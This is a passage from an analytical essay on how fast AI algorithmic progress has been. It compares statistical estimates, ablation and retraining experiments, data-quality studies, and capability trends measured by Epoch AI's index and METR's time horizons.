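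Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, who also worked on the Rosetta Stone study, objected that the result was largely due to two models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3. Shah argued that their developers had used huge amounts of compute to make up for inefficient methods. Later models would then look much more efficient by comparison, even if the best developers' methods had improved much less than that.

Scher reran the analysis without the two models. The median stayed at 16×, and the weighted average fell from 57× to 44×. Shah accepted that his specific claim was wrong, but he thought the average had changed a lot for the removal of two models, and he still considered the method unreliable because its results varied so much. Their forecasts were closer than their argument suggests, at least for one score level, where Shah predicted that required compute would fall roughly 13-fold over the next year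 and Scher predicted 20-fold.

Errors in the compute estimates are a bigger problem for this method than for a fitted equation, because it selects the models with the lowest estimates. If Epoch AI's figure for one model is far too low, that model is likely to end up on the line. An early version of Scher's analysis gave about 200× a year, partly because two models had the wrong compute figures.

Scher also compared two models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B and scored higher with about one-eleventh of the training compute, equivalent to a 47-fold reduction per year. But the newer model is a reasoning model and used about seven times as many tokens on the benchmark, so the extra tokens needed to run it offset part of the saving in training.

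### When developers choose their own compute

Ho and colleagues' equation assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any given time. In reality, some have better methods, and developers may choose how much compute to use after seeing how well their methods work. Whitfill (2025) argues in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* that this can bias the estimate in either direction.

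Suppose ten times as much compute adds 10 points to a model's score, and each year's better methods add 5 points. A year of better methods is then worth half of a tenfold increase in compute on a logarithmic scale, or 3.2× as much compute. Suppose also that a larger laboratory always uses ten times as much compute as a smaller one, and that both increase their compute 3.2× from the first year to the second.

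| | Equal methods | Larger laboratory's methods are 5 points better | Smaller laboratory's methods are 5 points better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1, smaller laboratory | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Year 1, larger laboratory | 60 | 65 | 55 |
| Year 2, smaller laboratory | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Year 2, larger laboratory | 70 | 75 | 65 |
| Estimated gain from 10× compute | 10 points | 15 points | 5 points |
| Estimated gain from a year of progress | 5 points | 2.5 points | 7.5 points |
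| Estimated algorithmic progress | 3.2× a year | 1.5× a year | 32× a year |

If the larger laboratory has better methods, it leads by 15 points instead of 10. An analyst who knows only compute and dates will credit all 15 points to compute, and will therefore credit compute with too much of the improvement between the two years and methods with too little. If the smaller laboratory has better methods, the analyst will make the opposite error.

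True progress is 3.2× a year in every column, and the fitted equation matches all four scores exactly. A good fit, such as the 91% in the language-model study, therefore does not rule out this bias.

Whitfill thinks such estimates could be too low or too high. A company with more data may also have better engineers, and so better methods. But a company with better methods may be able to lead with less data than its rivals. He simulated both situations using the dates and dataset sizes from the language-model study, with true progress in the use of data set at 45% a year. The estimate was 16.5% a year when better methods tended to go with more data (a correlation of 0.5) and 93% when they tended to go with less (a correlation of −0.5). Whitfill warns against taking the exact sizes of these errors seriously, since they depend on how much he assumed methods vary.

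Whitfill finds one hint that the real estimate is too high. The exponent *b* in the scaling law determines how much adding data helps. Experiments that hold methods fixed give a value of about 0.37, but Ho and colleagues estimated about 0.04. If a year of progress lowers the data term by 2.7% for the same amount of data, an exponent of 0.04 makes that year appear to be worth twice as much data, because doubling the data would also lower the term by 2.7%. With an exponent of 0.37, doubling the data lowers the term by 23%, so the same progress is worth only about 8% more data.

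By this reasoning, progress would be about nine times slower than the study found. If that applied to the overall rate, the 8-month halving time would become six years. Whitfill calls the calculation a first pass, because the exponents could differ for many other reasons. Ho and colleagues attribute the difference to the scale of the models in their sample. But in his Epoch AI article, Anson Ho calls the objection "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal".

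The Llama comparison avoids part of the problem because the models in each family share the same methods. But its estimate depends entirely on how typical those 12 models are, which is also uncertain.

### Unrecorded compute and tuning to benchmarks

Ho and colleagues left out improvements in post-training. The newer estimates use benchmark scores, which reflect post-training, but their compute figures mostly cover only the main stage of training. They therefore include benefits of post-training but not all of the compute it used.

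The error could be large for models with long post-training. Suppose an old model took 10²⁵ FLOP to train and a new one matches it with a recorded 10²⁴ FLOP, so the saving appears to be tenfold. If the new model also used an undisclosed 10²⁴ FLOP in post-training, the real saving is fivefold. Scher thinks post-training added less than 10% for the great majority of models in his sample, which would make little difference, but Grok 4 is an exception. The recorded figures also leave out the compute used to write synthetic training data or to train a teacher model.

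There isn't enough public data to estimate the rate of progress in post-training. Epoch AI lists an estimate that early reasoning models brought about a tenfold efficiency gain on some benchmarks, but that was a single change, not a yearly rate. It also cites Anthropic's informal estimate of 3× a year, which Anthropic published without explaining its method.

Developers can also raise benchmark scores without making a model much more useful, for example by training on similar questions. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* tested for this by comparing benchmarks from 2024 onwards on which large AI companies had reported results with those on which they had not. Models appeared 0.12 units more capable on the reported benchmarks. Random divisions of the benchmarks often produced differences of similar size, so the difference was not statistically significant.

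The difference may still matter for estimates of algorithmic progress. At the average *k* of 0.168, a gain of 0.12 units is equivalent to about doubling compute. If tuning had raised newer models' scores by that much over two years, true progress would be about 4× a year instead of 6×. The test could also miss some tuning, since training on one mathematics benchmark may raise scores on others that companies never report.

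### How fast, and whether faster

In his February 2026 Epoch AI article, Ho settled on 10× a year (80% interval 2× to 50×), although the error bars of the estimates he reviewed run from about 1.1× to 300×. He argues that different methods are unlikely to agree on rapid progress by chance. This is reasonable, but the estimates are not fully independent, because Ho led two of the main studies and Scher used Epoch AI's compute figures. An error in shared data could affect several results at once.

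Comparisons between individual models also make rapid progress plausible. According to the same article, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3 but did much better on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Ho calculates that this implies progress of 2× to 5× a year. But 10× a year would mean a millionfold gain between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, which came out almost six years apart. Ho finds that hard to explain by changes in algorithms alone, since the two models' designs are fairly similar.

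The evidence makes a rate of several times a year plausible, but it doesn't support any precise figure.

The increase from 3× a year in the older study to 6×, 16× or 60× in newer ones doesn't establish that progress has sped up, because the studies measure different things.

| Study | Models | Measure of performance | Yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | 2012–2023 | Loss on standard texts, before post-training | 2.8× |
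| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Mostly 2023–2025 | Combined score from 38 benchmarks | 6× |
| MIRI | 2023–2025 | Average of ten benchmarks, catch-up only | 16–60× |

Newer methods can also give low rates. Epoch AI's list includes a 2025 estimate by Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker of 3× a year, with a 95% interval of 2× to 40×. This estimate also reflects some post-training gains.

Ho and colleagues tested for a speed-up in their data by allowing the rate of progress to change once, trying each year from 2016 to 2020 as the date of the change. Progress was faster after the change in every case, but the difference was usually slight and was pronounced only for 2017. They saw no strong evidence of a drastic speed-up, though their data were too noisy to rule out a smaller one. To find out whether progress has accelerated since, analysts would need to apply the same method and the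 same measure of performance to both periods.

The worked example for effective compute uses 3× a year, which is defensible, but most of these intervals also include 2× and 10×.

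## Experiments that retrain old and new language models

Statistical estimates reveal little about why newer models are better. Experiments can reveal more, because a researcher can train an old design and a new one on the same text and measure how much compute each needs to reach the same loss. The experiments use tiny models to keep costs down, so applying the results to large models requires extrapolation.

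In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Hans Gundlach, Alex Fogelson and colleagues at MIT tried to find out which inventions produced the 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues had estimated for 2012 to 2023. They tested individual components, compared whole designs at increasing amounts of compute, and then extrapolated to 2023 levels of compute.

### Ablations

The MIT team built a modern transformer with only 3.6 million parameters. In each ablation, they swapped one component for an alternative, retuned the learning rate, and measured how much compute the model needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest that every version could reach.

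| Newer choice | Older choice | What it affects | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normalising before each layer | Normalising after each layer | Keeps the numbers inside the network in a stable range | 1.87× |
| AdamW | Gradient descent (SGD) | The rule for adjusting parameters | 1.67× |
| Rotary encoding | Sinusoidal encoding | How the model keeps track of word order | 1.44× |
| SwiGLU | GeLU | How each unit of the network responds to its input | 1.17× |
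| Cosine schedule | Inverse-square-root schedule | How the step size shrinks during training | Under 1.05× |

If these gains were independent, they would multiply. Starting from an LSTM, the network type most language models used before the transformer, the individual gains multiply to 21.7×. But when the team compared the modern transformer directly with the LSTM, the gain was only 7.9×. Most of the shortfall comes from components that researchers added to the transformer after 2017. Their individual gains multiply to 3.55×, but using all of them together reduced the compute needed by a factor of only 1.33.

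The team explains this by analogy with a Model T engine, which might run far worse in a modern car than in a Model T because the other parts weren't designed to fit it. An ablation likewise puts one old component into a new language model, and some of the drop in performance comes from the mismatch. Multiplying ablation results will therefore tend to overestimate total progress.

The size of the overlap is uncertain. The team took the 7.9× and 1.33× from lines fitted through many training runs, but individual runs give 5.9× and 2.7×.

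The team then included estimates from other research for three improvements it hadn't tested: about 3× for better training text, 1.6× for better ways of splitting text into tokens, and 2× for mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token. This brought the total to about 76×, but the gain it wanted to explain was 290 times larger.

### A gap that grows with compute

All of these tests used small models. To see whether the gains change with scale, the team trained transformers of 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs of 1.6 to 20.5 million. For each design they fitted the best results to

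loss − 1.9 = *A* / *C*ᵅ

Here *C* is training compute, *A* is a constant, and 1.9 is the team's estimate of the loss that no model could remove. The fitted exponent α, which determines how quickly loss falls as compute grows, was 0.093 for the modern transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM.

The difference between the transformer's scaling exponent (0.093) and the LSTM's (0.067) compounds as compute grows. If a transformer's compute increases tenfold, an LSTM's must increase about 24-fold to match the improvement (10 to the power 0.093/0.067). In the experiments, the LSTM needed 7.9 times the transformer's compute to reach a loss of 5.3 and 29 times as much to reach 4.4. The team extrapolates that the gap was already about 77× at the compute levels of 2017, the year the transformer appeared.

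The transformer is therefore a scale-dependent improvement, while the later components depend on scale little or not at all. A transformer with four of them reverted had an exponent of 0.089, so its gap to the modern version would grow only about 1.1× for each tenfold increase in compute. Transformers trained with SGD also scaled at almost the same rate as those trained with AdamW.

The team calculated that a second improvement, a better balance between model size and the amount of training text, also depends on scale. A developer with a fixed compute budget can train a large model on a little text or a smaller one on more. In 2020, researchers led by Jared Kaplan advised putting most of any extra compute into size. Under their advice, a developer with ten times the budget would make the model 5.4 times as large and use 1.9 times as much text. In 2022, the developers of the Chinchilla model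 showed that size and text should grow at about the same rate.

The team assumed that the Chinchilla formula for loss is correct and calculated how much compute a developer would have wasted by following Kaplan's earlier rule. The estimated saving from dropping that rule is only 1.2× at 10²⁰ FLOP, but about 18× at 10²⁴. This assumes that developers followed Kaplan's rule before 2022, which the team admits is unclear for many models.

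### Extrapolating to 2023

The team took 1.3 × 10²² FLOP as typical of notable models in 2023 and extended its results to that level.

| Change | Compute-equivalent gain at 2023 compute | Share of the total (logarithmic) |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to early transformer | 352× | 72% |
| Better balance of model size and text | 3.7× | 16% |
| Later components and mixture of experts | 2.6× | 12% |
| All changes | About 3,360× | 100% |

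The two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of the 3,360× total. That total averages 2.1× a year over eleven years, compared with 2.8× in the statistical study. The remaining gap is 6.5-fold. The team left out better text and tokens because it thought the estimates were too uncertain, but including them would bring the total to about 17,000×.

A close match wouldn't be strong confirmation, however, because both totals are very uncertain extrapolations and could agree by luck.

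For small models trained with 10¹⁶ FLOP, the team estimates that algorithms became only about 20 times as efficient, less than the 32-fold gain that Moore's law gives over a decade. The same inventions helped developers with large budgets far more than those with small budgets.

### Two rates for the same models

When the size of an improvement depends on scale, the measured rate of progress depends on which old method the analyst compares against. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* illustrates this with a series of modern mixture-of-experts transformers, each trained with more compute than the last but otherwise the same.

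Measured against an LSTM, the series improves by about 63% a year, because each new model uses more compute and the LSTM falls further behind as compute grows. The other reference is a dense transformer, which uses its whole network for every token. The team estimates that mixture of experts halves the compute needed at any scale, so the gain over the dense transformer is 2× for both the first and last models in the series, or growth of 0% a year.

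Both rates are correct. Nobody invents anything during the series, so the 63% reflects one old invention becoming more valuable as budgets grow. The example of *n*² and *n* log *n* steps gave the same illusion. An analyst could keep measuring rapid progress relative to LSTMs for decades, even if no developer improved on today's transformers.

The 0% is probably too low. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) cites two studies in which the advantage of mixture of experts grows with compute. One estimates a 7× advantage at 10²² FLOP, and the other estimates 20× at 10²⁰ FLOP. If either is right, the series would improve against a dense transformer too, though again only because of larger compute budgets. Scale-dependent changes would then account for more than 88%.

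It's less clear how much this affected the earlier statistical estimate. In the comments on *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (Byrnes, 2026), one reader points out that Ho and colleagues had many models from after 2018 that differed in both date and compute. If later models had been no better than earlier ones with the same compute, the fit should have shown no progress. The same reader adds that the result is very noisy because date and compute rise together so closely in the data. Ho has since largely accepted that scale dependence inflated his estimate.

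### How far the extrapolation can be trusted

The experiments were very small. The final runs took three days on eight V100s, a chip from 2017. The models read passages of only 128 tokens, so the benefits of methods that help with long documents would hardly have shown up.

In his Epoch AI article, Ho says the results lend "quite a bit of weight" to the argument for scale dependence, but that the team is "heroically extrapolating". He was discussing the first version of the paper, which used runs of at most 10¹⁸ FLOP, and under 10¹⁷ for LSTMs, to estimate gains at 10²³. He notes that whether a gain depends on scale might itself change with scale, and he doesn't want to rely too heavily on one paper.

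The total is very sensitive to the exponents. The team varied the difference between the transformer's and the LSTM's exponents by 25% in each direction. If the line still has to pass through the measured loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total ranges from 485× to 35,860×, or 1.75× to 2.6× a year. Without that condition, it ranges from 17× to over 2 million×. The two scale-dependent changes remain the largest part of progress in every case.

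Revisions to the paper have also changed the total. The abstract on its ICML conference page still gives 6,930×, about twice the figure in the revised text.

The LSTM's exponent is the weakest part of the evidence. Researchers spent years learning how to scale transformers well but have published very little on scaling LSTMs. When the team turned off dropout, a technique that earlier LSTM researchers had recommended, a test model's loss fell from 6.5 to 5.9. Better settings for large LSTMs could shrink the gap with transformers considerably.

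The study also stops in 2023, leaves out post-training, and includes no experiments on training text. Ho thinks this last omission matters, because models kept improving in 2025 without much growth in training compute, and better data explains this more easily than scale-dependent algorithms do.

### The NanoGPT speedrun

Gundlach later looked for progress that doesn't depend on scale. *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (Gundlach, 2026) analyses the NanoGPT speedrun, a public competition to train a small language model to a fixed loss as fast as possible on eight H100s. Contestants must use the same text and a model of about 124 million active parameters, similar to OpenAI's smallest 2019 GPT-2 model. They publish the code and training record of every winning entry, so the data are much better than those for commercial models.

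Gundlach had AI systems estimate how much compute each record used. He found that the compute required had fallen about 30-fold, equivalent to 1.6× a year from 2019 to 2026. Almost all of the time saved came from doing fewer operations. Better use of the chips gave a speed-up of only about 1.1×, though the starting code was already well optimised.

The yearly rate depends on the start date. Gundlach counts from 2019 because the competition's first model imitated GPT-2, but the competition began in 2024. A 30-fold gain over its roughly two years would be more than 5× a year. Contestants could probably move that fast partly because other researchers had already invented many of the methods they needed.

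Gundlach warns that contestants tune their entries to this one test and that some of their tricks won't work on larger models, as the competition's founder, Keller Jordan, has said. The gains were slightly larger for small models than for bigger ones, the opposite of the pattern with the transformer. For 2019 to 2023, the speedrun's rate implies a gain of 6.8×, but the MIT experiments account for only 2.85×. Gundlach blames tuning for part of the difference and thinks his team probably missed some inventions too.

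### GPT-2 for $73

A related project uses better training text as well as better methods. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, maintains nanochat, a program for training small chatbots. In a January 2026 post quoted by Willison (2026), he compared it with the largest version of GPT-2, which OpenAI trained for seven days on 32 of Google's TPU chips. That training would have cost about $43,000 at cloud prices. Karpathy beat that model's average score on 22 tests with about three hours of training on eight H100s, for $73. The cost fell 600-fold in seven years, or about 2.5× a year. nanochat's documentation lists later runs that cut the training time by a further 9%.

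The 600× includes cheaper hardware, so it isn't a measure of algorithmic progress. Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, suggests how it might break down.

| Source of saving | Factor | Share of the total (logarithmic) |
|---|---|---|
| Better training text | 8× | 33% |
| Cheaper hardware | 6× | 28% |
| Better learning algorithms | 5× | 25% |
| Code better suited to the chips | 2.5× | 14% |

This split is an informed guess. Byrnes took the hardware factor from Epoch AI's older estimate of 30% a year, chose the other factors to fit his reading of the research, and says he didn't check the details. If the split is right, learning algorithms improved by only about 26% a year.

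Gundlach broke down the gain in an earlier result, Karpathy's 2024 reproduction of GPT-2 for $672, and attributed about 10× to hardware, compared with Byrnes's 6×. The difference comes mostly from the speed Gundlach uses for the H100, 1,979 trillion operations a second, which is twice the chip's ordinary speed for 16-bit numbers. At the ordinary speed, Gundlach's rental prices give a gain of about 5.5×.

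In Scher's terms, all of this is catch-up progress, because Karpathy reproduced a result that OpenAI had already achieved.

### Data or algorithms

Byrnes's largest factor is better training text, and some researchers think it explains most of what people call algorithmic progress. Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that few changes to algorithms had a large effect in the preceding years. Over the same period, he says, developers moved from barely filtered web pages to text chosen or written to teach the skills that benchmarks measure. His main example is Alibaba's Qwen3, which has nearly the same design as Meta's older Llama 2 but performs far better. He also points to the money AI companies spend on expert-written examples. Scale AI and Surge AI, which supply such data, each had revenue of around $1 billion.

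Millidge admitted he had no detailed evidence and proposed training old and new designs on old and new text to see which change helps more. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, ran a version of this experiment. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they picked one published recipe, meaning a model design with its training settings, and one public collection of text. They trained combinations of the two with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. Loss isn't a fair measure when the training texts differ, so they scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions.

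Switching from 2019 to 2025 training text reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12 (1.51× per year), and switching training recipes reduced it by a factor of 3.7 (1.24× per year).

Patel and Han describe the gains from text and recipe as mostly independent, because adding a separate effect for each explains 88% of the variation in scores. Their total doesn't quite fit this. Independent gains would multiply to 44×, while changing both together gave 1.57× a year, or about 15× over six years. In the ablations at MIT, the combined gain fell short of the product of the separate gains by a similar proportion. Effects that add up in benchmark points can still overlap when converted into compute, unless each tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of points.

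The result doesn't contradict the MIT study, because the experiment excludes both large, scale-dependent improvements. Its oldest recipe, GPT-2's, already uses a transformer, and Patel and Han looked for the best balance of model size and text for every combination. They compared data with the smaller, later algorithmic changes, which the MIT team had also found saved little.

Better data may matter less for large models. Patel and Han think small models benefit from strict filtering because they have little room for useless text, while large ones can absorb almost anything. Strict filtering also leaves less text, so a developer of a large model would have to train on the same pages dozens of times. Forethought cites a study that found it is best not to filter at all when there is enough compute. Later training recipes also made large runs more stable and practical, a benefit that small experiments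 can't measure.

Which training text is better depends on the test. In the experiment, models trained on the Pile, a collection that includes patents, legal opinions and computer code, did much worse than those trained on the older OpenWebText, which consists of web pages that Reddit users had recommended. Patel and Han suggest that the Pile's specialised material did little to prepare models for questions in everyday English. Models trained on the Pile could well do better on a programming benchmark.

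Gundlach doubts that most progress comes from better data. Karpathy matched a version of GPT-2 with a tenth as much training text, but better text may explain only part of that reduction. OpenAI had trained GPT-2 on the same pages many times, and probably not with the best balance of model size and text. With fresh text and a better balance, it could have saved much of the compute without improving the quality of the text. Gundlach estimates the gain from text quality alone at about 2–4× over the period. He finds the argument for data more convincing on specialised tests such as FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems.

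Evidence from larger runs is mixed. The MIT team cites a study that compared training text at 10²⁰ to 10²² FLOP. Most older web collections were within a factor of three of one another, but the study claims a tenfold gain for its own new collection.

Part of the disagreement comes from how performance is measured. Ho and colleagues used loss on fixed collections of text. Byrnes argues that better training data lowers this loss only slightly but can raise benchmark scores a lot. If so, better data explains little of the older estimate of 2.8× a year and much more of the newer estimates that use benchmarks. Data improvements and algorithmic progress also overlap. One commenter on Byrnes's post would count text written by AI models as algorithmic progress, since developers need better algorithms to produce it.

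The evidence favors better training data as the explanation for small models' gains in benchmark scores since 2019. Nobody has published a comparable experiment on models near the frontier, and the developers of those models keep their training data secret.

### Amodei's 4× a year

Dario Amodei has given a higher estimate than any of these experimental rates. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, published in January 2025, he guessed that progress was "maybe ~4x/year". Amodei runs Anthropic, the developer of Claude, and so has seen private results. He wrote that companies regularly find "compute multipliers", most about 1.2×, some 2× and a few 10×. A 2020 paper from his former team estimated 1.68× a year.

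Byrnes thinks the figure of 4× a year must include some double counting. Over seven years, that rate would compound to a 16,000-fold gain, which he can't reconcile with how little transformers have changed.

Suppose a company uses 60% of its chips' peak speed. It buys more chips, which are harder to coordinate, and the figure falls to 40%. Its engineers then bring it back to 60%. The company might record a 1.5× algorithmic gain, but an outsider sees the figure unchanged at 60% and has already counted the extra chips as growth in compute.

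In the second example, a new chip can work with shorter numbers, and engineers adapt their training methods to use them, which cuts costs by a factor of 1.3. The company might again credit its algorithms, but a record of chip prices and speeds already includes the gain as better hardware, so multiplying the estimates of algorithmic and hardware progress would count it twice.

Some commenters on Byrnes's post pointed out that Amodei gave 4× as the current rate, not an average since 2018. Byrnes accepted the correction but still reads Amodei's account as implying at least a 3,000-fold gain over seven years. Another commenter thought the multipliers obviously included better data, which would make 4× easier to believe. Byrnes replied that Amodei's wording suggests otherwise.

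A third commenter collected figures on how much of their chips' peak speed developers achieve in training: 30% in one system from 2019, 46% for Google's PaLM in 2022 and 39% for Meta's Llama 4 in 2025. These figures changed so little that better use of chips can't have added much to yearly progress. This supports Byrnes's point that work on using chips better mostly keeps up with growing clusters. The same commenter listed 15 methods that the MIT team hadn't tested, including an optimiser called Muon that may give a 2× gain by itself. Gundlach replied that his team had only tried to explain progress up to 2023.

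Amodei's 4× is most naturally read as covering everything that makes training cheaper, including better chips. He says that new hardware has the same effect as better algorithms, complains that the older 1.68× leaves hardware out, and later describes the 4× as the yearly fall in a cost curve. Dividing 4× by the 1.49× a year from chip prices leaves about 2.7×, close to the statistical estimate of 2.8×. On this reading, anyone who uses 4× for algorithms alone and then multiplies it by hardware gains counts those gains twice. However, Amodei's figure is a guess with no published data behind it, so it can't confirm the other estimates.

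### Progress at a fixed amount of compute

In three calculations, progress is about 1.6× a year when compute stays small or fixed. The speedrun gives 1.61×, an earlier version of the MIT results gives 1.58× at 10¹⁸ FLOP, and Patel and Han found 1.57×. The agreement is partly a coincidence, because Patel and Han's figure includes gains from better data and starts after the transformer was introduced, while the MIT figure includes the transformer but no gains from data. Gundlach calls the match between the speedrun and MIT figures suspiciously close.

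All three rates are well below the 2.8× a year from the statistical study. Forethought, using the MIT team's earlier numbers, estimates that holding compute at 10¹⁸ FLOP would have roughly halved the speed of algorithmic progress, and most of the remaining progress would have come from a single invention, the transformer.

Much of the progress analysts have measured may therefore continue only while compute grows. If budgets were frozen and algorithms improved only 1.6× a year, effective compute in the worked example would grow about 2.4× a year instead of 4.5×.

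## Whether measured AI ability has followed its inputs

Premise 3 is that AI ability has risen as chips and algorithms have improved, and because of those improvements. The best evidence for the causal claim comes from scaling laws, which describe how loss falls smoothly when researchers train the same kind of model with more compute.

### Scaling laws

In the MIT team's scaling law for modern transformers, the reducible loss (the part that more training can remove) falls as a power of compute, with an exponent of 0.093. Ten times as much compute therefore cuts reducible loss by 19%, and halving that loss takes about 1,700 times as much compute.

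Suppose a model starts with a reducible loss of 1.00.

| Fall in reducible loss | Required increase in compute |
|---|---|
| 1.00 to 0.80 | 11× |
| 0.80 to 0.60 | 22× |
| 0.60 to 0.40 | 78× |

Each step lowers the loss by the same amount but needs a larger multiple of compute than the last. A given percentage fall in reducible loss always needs the same multiple, so reducible loss falls by a steady percentage each year if compute grows exponentially. If effective compute grows 15× a year, as in the worked example, reducible loss falls about 22% a year. These numbers are only illustrative because the exponent comes from tiny models.

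### From loss to completed tasks

A lower loss does not translate directly into more completed tasks. Loss is an average over all the tokens in a text, and most of them have little to do with whether an answer is right. A model can improve greatly on the few tokens that decide a calculation while its average loss barely changes. Post-training can also make a model better at solving problems without making it better at predicting ordinary text.

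Errors also add up over long tasks. Suppose every step carries the same risk of a mistake, and one mistake ruins the task.

| Errors per step | Success on 10 steps | Success on 100 steps | Task length with 50% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 82% | 13% | 34 steps |
| 1% | 90% | 37% | 69 steps |
| 0.5% | 95% | 61% | 138 steps |

Each time a model's error rate halves, the length of task it can complete in 50% of attempts doubles. If the error rate fell by a steady percentage, task length would grow exponentially, even if scores on short tasks hardly changed. In practice the relationship is looser, because models can notice and correct some of their mistakes.

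Scaling laws therefore can't replace direct measurements of ability. The two main series are the Epoch Capabilities Index and METR's time horizon.

### How Epoch AI builds its index

Epoch AI finds that a benchmark tends to become too easy for the best models within one to three years, so the index combines many of them.

The method relies on models that have taken several of the same tests, which link easy benchmarks to hard ones. Epoch AI uses a similar approach for a separate index of mathematical ability, where the chance that a model answers a question correctly is

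probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(θ − *b*)))

θ is the model's ability, *b* is the question's difficulty, and *a* sets how sharply the chance rises with ability. If *a* is 1, a model whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance. One unit more ability raises this to 73%, a second to 88% and a third to 95%. Steady gains in ability thus add less and less to the score as a benchmark saturates, and the index corrects for this.

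Epoch AI sets the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150, but the size of a point between or beyond these models depends on the assumed curve. The essay *General capability – and capabilities generally – have no good y-axis* compares this to IQ, where a rise from 115 to 130 may not be the same increase in intelligence as a rise from 85 to 100. So if the yearly gain in points doubles, usefulness doesn't necessarily grow twice as fast.

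### The trend break of 2024

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on the index rose almost twice as fast after April 2024 as before. Epoch AI used the 17 models that set a new record, out of 149 released from December 2021 to December 2025. It fitted two straight lines that met at a break and tried 5,000 dates for the break, of which 8 April 2024 gave the smallest errors. The best score rose 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 points a year after it. The rate increased by 85%, which Epoch AI's summary rounds up to 90%.

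The size and date of the break are uncertain. The 90% interval for the speed-up runs from 1.3× to 3.1×, and the interval for the date runs from March 2023 to August 2024. The date interval starts three days after the release of GPT-4. Over the next 13 months the record rose only about 1.5 points, so GPT-4's long lead probably accounts for some of the measured speed-up.

Two lines always fit at least as well as one, so Epoch AI also used statistical tests that penalise the extra line. These favoured a break, but only moderately (Bayes factor of 5.7). The analysis did not compare the break with a smooth acceleration. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* acknowledges that real accelerations may be more gradual than its own single-break method assumes.

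Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to early data on four measures of AI ability, then compared how well each predicted later models' results. The curves included straight lines, exponentials and a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date. Progress had sped up on three of the measures: the index, METR's time horizon and the mathematics index. On these three, separate straight lines for reasoning models and other models predicted best. Reasoning models started from a higher level and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. Several accelerating curves predicted nearly as well, so the test can't determine the exact shape of the trend.

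The fourth measure, based on the coding benchmark WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. Models get only five attempts at each task and can't use outside tools, conditions that developers have not focused on in recent training. Epoch AI also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, too little to detect a modest change.

The index has risen steadily since the break. Epoch AI fitted a straight line to 13 record-setting reasoning models and found a rate of 14 points a year since September 2024. The earlier estimate was 15.5, but it covered different dates and used an older version of the scores, so a range of 14 to 16 is reasonable. The public models released since the break don't clearly show a second speed-up. From December 2025 to June 2026, the record rose 7.4 points, or about 15 a year.

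Unreleased models may show a second speed-up. According to Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, METR studied Anthropic's internal version of the index and estimated that it rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before. METR attributes most of the increase to AI helping with the research. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* gives an interval of about 1.3× to 3× and notes that the acceleration is hard to see without the internal models. Naam adds that Anthropic was partly catching up with its competitors, which can make one company's progress faster than the frontier's.

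### METR's time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures their ability by how long tasks take people. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa and colleagues (2025) timed people with relevant expertise on software and research tasks, then had AI models attempt the same tasks. For each model, they fitted a curve relating its chance of success to the time a task takes a person. The model's time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, had a time horizon of around 50 minutes.

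One of the paper's main authors explains in a METR (2026) note on the measure's limitations that a two-hour time horizon refers to an amount of human labour, not to how long a model can work alone. The model may need much more or less time for the same task.

Kwa and colleagues found that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and that growth might have sped up in 2024. METR recalculated the trend in *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), using 228 tasks instead of 170.

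| Period | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Growth per year, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6× |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9× |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17× |

The figure for growth since 2019 on the new tasks still uses old estimates for models from before 2023. Growth is faster in recent years with either set of tasks, but the speed-up is larger with the new set. The revision cut the estimated time horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%. METR thinks the added tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty.

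In March 2026, METR corrected another problem, a curve-fitting mistake that had inflated the time horizons of recent models more than those of earlier ones (METR, 2026, *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*). The correction lowered recent estimates by up to 20%, but this has little effect on the trend. Even if the estimates for the newest models fell by the full 20% and those for early 2024 models stayed the same, the doubling time would rise only from 89 days to about 92.

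Doublings of AI time horizons may not all be equally hard. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed results for 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a task takes people. He found that tasks that take people 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks that take them 30. Extending the time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

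Frontier models crossed this easy stretch in 2023 and 2024, so the scale could explain some of the measured acceleration, but probably not all of it. In METR's January figures, the time horizon rose from 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 nine months later. Both horizons are above the easy stretch, and the rise amounts to a doubling every 113 days. However, both estimates are noisy, and the interval for Opus 4.5 runs from 170 to 729 minutes.

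### The ceiling on time horizons

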